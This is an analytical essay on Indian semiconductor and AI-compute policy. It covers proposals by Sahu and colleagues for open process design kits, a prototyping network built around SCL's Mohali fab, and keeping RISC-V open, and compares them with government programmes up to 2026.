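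Others would rather India gained leverage over its suppliers. One essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues argues against a "sovereignty moonshot" and says India should look for bottlenecks in the supply chain where it could become a supplier, such as packaging and testing processors. The reasoning is that other countries would hesitate to cut off a country they depended on, but a stock of imported GPUs would not deter them. Another essay warns about how much water and electricity large data centres need, which Sahu and his colleagues also wanted governments to consider before building them.

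ORF Middle East thinks demand gives India leverage, because India has one of the largest and fastest-growing groups of frontier AI users. The Pathway paper relied on the same idea when it proposed bargaining with cloud companies. Bhandari thinks the Mythos episode should worry anyone who expected India's market to win it special access. I think that is too much to conclude from one model that Anthropic restricted for security reasons. India's large market could still get it better prices and more local data storage.

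Bhandari himself wants India to find and build hardware that other countries will need. Imported GPUs are sold at world market prices, so sharing them fairly does not make them cheap, and India learns little about making anything by buying them. His main example is advanced packaging, which places memory very close to the processor and needs connecting parts that a factory can make with older technology. He is encouraged by ASML, which was a distant third in its market in the 1990s and later came to dominate it. But ASML is a famous success, and we can learn little from its history about how often such bets fail. A packaging industry would also take years to build, so it would not help Indian researchers who need GPUs now.

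These positions are partly compatible. Sahu and his colleagues also wanted India to help make AI hardware, and a reserve of GPUs for security and public research does not prevent that. Whether to expand from 38,000 GPUs to 100,000 is a harder decision, because the money for the extra GPUs could pay for a lot of building. The answer depends on how heavily Indians use the GPUs they already have, which the official count does not measure. Arindam Goswami, one of Sahu's former colleagues, made this point in the title of an October 2026 article listed by the Takshashila Institution, "India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results".

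## How did he think India should build a chip industry?

Sahu thought India should start with its chip designers, most of whose work goes into foreign companies' products, and make it cheap for them to turn their own designs into working chips. With Pranay Kotasthane, he proposed that publicly funded fabs publish the technical files designers need and that the state-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) make the chips. With Rijesh Panicker, he argued that India should help keep RISC-V open to everyone. The government now runs a manufacturing service much like the one Sahu and Kotasthane described but has done far less to publish the files.

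### Many designers, few chips

The 25 largest fabless companies, which design chips and pay others to make them, all have design centres in India. *Siliconpolitik v2025* (Kotasthane, 2025) cites a report by Stephen Ezell of ITIF for this. Sahu interviewed Ezell about the report in April 2024 and asked whether India was ready for a greater role in chip supply chains, according to the podcast directory Chartable (2024).

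Yet India has few chip products of its own. Sahu and Kotasthane tried to explain why in *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes*, a 2024 essay for the Takshashila Institution. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check a chip. The government's India Semiconductor Mission, which subsidises fabs, packaging plants and chip design, was already helping some start-ups and universities get this software. Sahu and Kotasthane thought designers also needed shared research facilities and affordable process design kits.

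### Process design kits

A process design kit (PDK) is the set of files a fab gives designers for one of its manufacturing processes. It contains rules about the shapes the fab can print, models of how its transistors behave, and a library of small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. EDA software uses the kit to check that the fab can make the chip and to predict how well it will work. Each process has its own kit, so a company can't simply take a finished design to another fab.

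Fabs keep their kits secret because they spend heavily on their processes and don't want competitors to copy them. Peter Baltus, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research* that a large foundry could lose millions of euros a day if a copycat took a tenth of its sales. Designers therefore have to sign non-disclosure agreements and often pay large fees.

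A start-up may not have the money or contacts to get a kit, and students may learn the theory of chip design without ever preparing a design for a real fab. Secrecy also stops engineers from building on each other's work. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* explains that until the first open kit appeared, a researcher who got free design software to work with a fab's process couldn't publish the fix.

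Sahu and Kotasthane put the cost of designing a chip from scratch at $25 to 30 million, even for an older 65-nanometre (nm) process. (The nanometre figure is roughly the size of the smallest features, so newer processes have lower figures.) They do not say how much of the cost is for the kit. A start-up with a free kit would still have to pay for engineers and for software licences, which can cost around a million euros per engineer per year before discounts. An open kit would most help universities that already have the software.

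They also worry that someone could hide a backdoor in a kit that outsiders can't inspect. Opening the kit would let engineers check its standard circuits but not what the fab did during manufacturing, so the armed forces would still need a fab they trusted.

### The proposed network

Sahu and Kotasthane wanted three public institutions, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, IIT Bombay and SCL, to publish their kits. The two universities would open their research fabs to outside researchers and companies. A consortium would then collect designs from across the country and send them to SCL's fab in Mohali, with a subsidy from the India Semiconductor Mission or a planned national research centre. Later, the network could add foundries in friendly countries such as Singapore.

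Pooling designs saves money because a fab can put many of them on one silicon wafer. Elles Raaijmakers, a researcher in Baltus's group, got 100 chips for €10,000 from a foundry with an open kit. The group usually pays about €25,000 for 25 to 50 chips from a commercial foundry, even with a discount. But her chips took a year to arrive, which would be a long wait for a start-up.

The plan borrows from Australia and Canada. The Australian National Fabrication Facility lets researchers and companies use equipment at 21 institutions for a fee, but it doesn't publish its kits. CMC Microsystems, a Canadian non-profit, provides software and open kits and subsidises manufacturing at eight partner foundries worldwide.

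Neither country is an example of a state-owned fab opening its own design kit. Germany is a better precedent, because its national research foundry, IHP, has done this, but Sahu and Kotasthane mention it only briefly.

They write that India's public fabs had "inexplicably" not opened their kits. Officials may have been cautious about secrecy, since SCL makes chips for the space agency and for defence research. SCL also had less to gain from opening its kit than a commercial fab would. Baltus says older foundries open their kits to replace customers who have moved to newer foundries. SCL has long had the government as a customer.

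The essay includes no budget and no estimate of how many designers would use the network. In a post on an Indian open-source forum, the Takshashila Institution called the essay a "preliminary analysis" and asked for comments.

### What happened to the plan

Much of the network now exists, at least for students. The ChipIN Centre in Bengaluru groups their designs every three months and sends them to SCL, which makes them on its 180nm process, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. In the year to November 2025, 46 institutions submitted 122 designs in five rounds (The Tribune, *122 design tapeouts by 46 institutions across country in 5 MPW shuttles*). The Press Information Bureau (2025) counted 56 finished chips by December. Convergence India reports that SCL has also met 32 chip design start-ups to discuss problems with prototyping 180nm chips at Mohali. The student service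 is part of Chips to Startup, a government programme that began before Sahu and Kotasthane wrote their essay, so the essay probably wasn't the cause.

SCL's modernisation has been slower. The government announced it in 2022 and allocated ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion), but did not invite bids until February 2025, according to Mittal and Bhandari's *Revisiting the Usage of Refurbished Equipment in India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2025). The aim was to increase production from 500–600 wafers a month to 1,500, which is very small for a commercial fab but would be plenty for prototypes.

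In November 2025, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised SCL ₹4,500 crore over three years, less than half the original allocation. Sharma (2025), in *Govt to infuse ₹4.5K-cr in SCL Mohali*, reports that he said SCL would stay in government hands and make chips for students, researchers and start-ups. This is very close to the role Sahu and Kotasthane wanted for it. Vaishnaw also promised a hundredfold increase in production, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to roughly triple the number of wafers.

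The government has opened much less of the design information. In July 2026, SCL agreed to offer the kit for its 1.2-micrometre process through a state training platform, according to Evertiq's *NIELIT, SCL collaborate to advance chip innovation in India* (2026). Students and companies can download it after logging in with Aadhaar, India's national identity system. This process makes features nearly seven times as large as SCL's 180nm process does, so it is useful mainly for teaching and simple circuits. Most foreign developers can't log in, though they could otherwise help improve free software for the process.

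A private Indian group, VSD, has done more for the 180nm process. By February 2026 it had made SCL's kit work with free design software and published its scripts, although it still lacked some proprietary data for predicting the electrical effects of a chip's wiring. Electronics For You's *Empowering Chip Design In India* reports that many students at smaller colleges already had Indian kits but not the expensive design (EDA) software. For those students, the main obstacle was the software, not the lack of open kits that Sahu and Kotasthane had identified. The government has since put EDA software in 315 universities, so a lack of open kits may matter more now than it did in 2024.

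Their idea of using foreign foundries has also made some progress. In April 2026, IIT Madras launched a kit for designing photonic chips, which process light, and planned for a Malaysian foundry to make the designs from July, according to Tech Observer's *IIT Madras Launches Indigenous Silicon Photonics Chip Design Tools* (2026).

### Can open kits lead to advanced chips?

The main objection to the plan is that open kits are mostly for old processes. The American foundry SkyWater opened a 130nm kit and GlobalFoundries a 180nm one, while the most advanced fabs work at 3nm and below. Nobody could make a competitive AI chip with these kits, and India would still depend on American companies for its AI hardware.

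But Sahu and Kotasthane wanted open kits to give students practical experience, let researchers test ideas and help start-ups reach the market sooner, not to produce AI chips. Open kits have done reasonably well at this abroad. Linux Pro Magazine reports that Google's programme made 360 designs, chosen from more than 600 submissions from 19 countries. Cars and home appliances also use many chips made on older processes. Engineers have used OpenROAD, a free design tool, for commercial chips at 12nm, so the skills and software can be useful on newer processes than the open kits cover.

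I think the step from prototype to product is a bigger problem. A start-up that tests a chip on SCL's 180nm process will have to redo much of the design to sell a version made on a newer process. India's first commercial fab, which Tata is building at Dholera with Taiwan's Powerchip, is due to open in 2028. Its design kit would probably be worth more to start-ups than SCL's. The government is subsidising the fab and could have asked for cheap access to the kit in return, though Powerchip might have refused.

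Relying on a private company's open kit is also risky. In January 2026, the quantum computing company IonQ announced that it was buying SkyWater for about $1.8 billion, according to course slides from Tampere University. Anyone who has the kit can keep using it, but a new owner could decide that small open-source orders are not worth taking. This is a good reason for India to have a public fab that takes them.

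### RISC-V

RISC-V is an open standard for a processor's basic instructions that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Arm and Intel own the most widely used alternatives. An Indian company can use RISC-V to design a processor without paying for a licence, though it still needs electronic design automation (EDA) software, a process design kit (PDK) and a fab.

In December 2023, Sahu and Panicker worried that the United States would restrict RISC-V to slow China's chip industry. They weren't sure how it could do so, since the standard is public and the non-profit that manages it, RISC-V International, had moved to Switzerland to stay neutral. In *A Potential Strategy to Navigate a Fractured RISC-V Ecosystem*, they suggested that Washington could limit what American members such as Google and Nvidia contribute, or restrict patented additions to the standard.

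China might then develop its own version. RISC-V lets designers add their own instructions, so processors can already differ, and common specifications help keep software compatible. If American and Chinese companies stopped agreeing on these specifications, Indian companies might have to choose a side or support both versions. Fear of breaking American rules could also discourage people from contributing, which would slow development for everyone.

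Sahu and Panicker recommended that India:

- spend more on its own RISC-V research, building on projects such as IIT Madras's Shakti processor
- work with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and with the US through the Quad
- use its position in RISC-V International to argue that the standard should stay open, like the protocols behind the internet
- prepare its companies to comply with US export controls

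They thought governments that worried about proliferation should control chip manufacturing or particular patents instead of the standard.

India has made progress on the first recommendation. *India Paves Dual RISC-V Tracks with C-DAC and Startup Silicon* (Razdan, 2025) reports that the state-run computing centre C-DAC is developing RISC-V processors, while start-ups are using the standard for small connected devices.

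India's influence over the standard is weaker. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* counts 24 premier members of RISC-V International, of which 12 are in China, nine in the US and none in India. American and Chinese companies, including Google and Huawei, still sat on the same technical committee. India benefits from their cooperation but probably couldn't do much to save it.

Both essays fit the Takshashila Institution's view that India should use its strength in design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain. But open kits and RISC-V mostly make India less dependent on other countries. Because anyone can use them, they don't make other countries depend on India. To create that dependence, Indian companies would have to design chips that foreign customers want and can't easily get elsewhere.

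Sahu later led the Indian half of the Maitri study with Australia.

### The government's plans in 2026

The government think tank NITI Aayog agrees that India should not try to catch up across the whole industry. Its *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026) recommends concentrating on design, advanced packaging, older processes and chips made from materials such as gallium nitride. It also calls for cheaper EDA software and more frequent shared manufacturing runs for start-ups and universities. It does not ask fabs to publish their design kits, and it recommends licensing Arm's processor designs.

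The roadmap is less selective than it sounds, because it calls for seven or eight fabs, including an advanced one at 14–7nm. NITI Aayog estimates that the industry will need $135–180 billion over ten years, at least a third of it from the government. In July 2026, the cabinet approved ₹1,27,500 crore (about $13.5 billion) for the next phase of its chip programme, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. That is less than a third of what NITI Aayog wants the government to commit.

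The new programme will pay for much of what Sahu and Kotasthane wanted, including central access to EDA software, shared manufacturing runs and better university fabs. But the India Semiconductor Mission requires companies that take its commercial design subsidies to keep their intellectual property and design files in India. This may stop foreign buyers from taking subsidised technology abroad. It could also prevent start-ups from publishing their designs for others to build on, one of the main benefits Sahu and Kotasthane expected from open kits.

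China could make the older-process fabs a poor investment. Sahu has written about China's chip industry, and his paper with Amit Kumar proposed India as an alternative source of older chips. Kotasthane, writing alone in December 2025, expected the 107 new fabs planned worldwide by 2030 to produce too many of these chips, and said Indian fabs would need guaranteed customers. NITI Aayog wants to provide them by requiring government bodies and industries such as telecoms and carmaking to buy Indian chips. This would keep the fabs busier, but the buyers would have to pay the difference if Indian chips cost more than Chinese ones. SCL's prototyping service needs far less money and does not have to compete with China on price.
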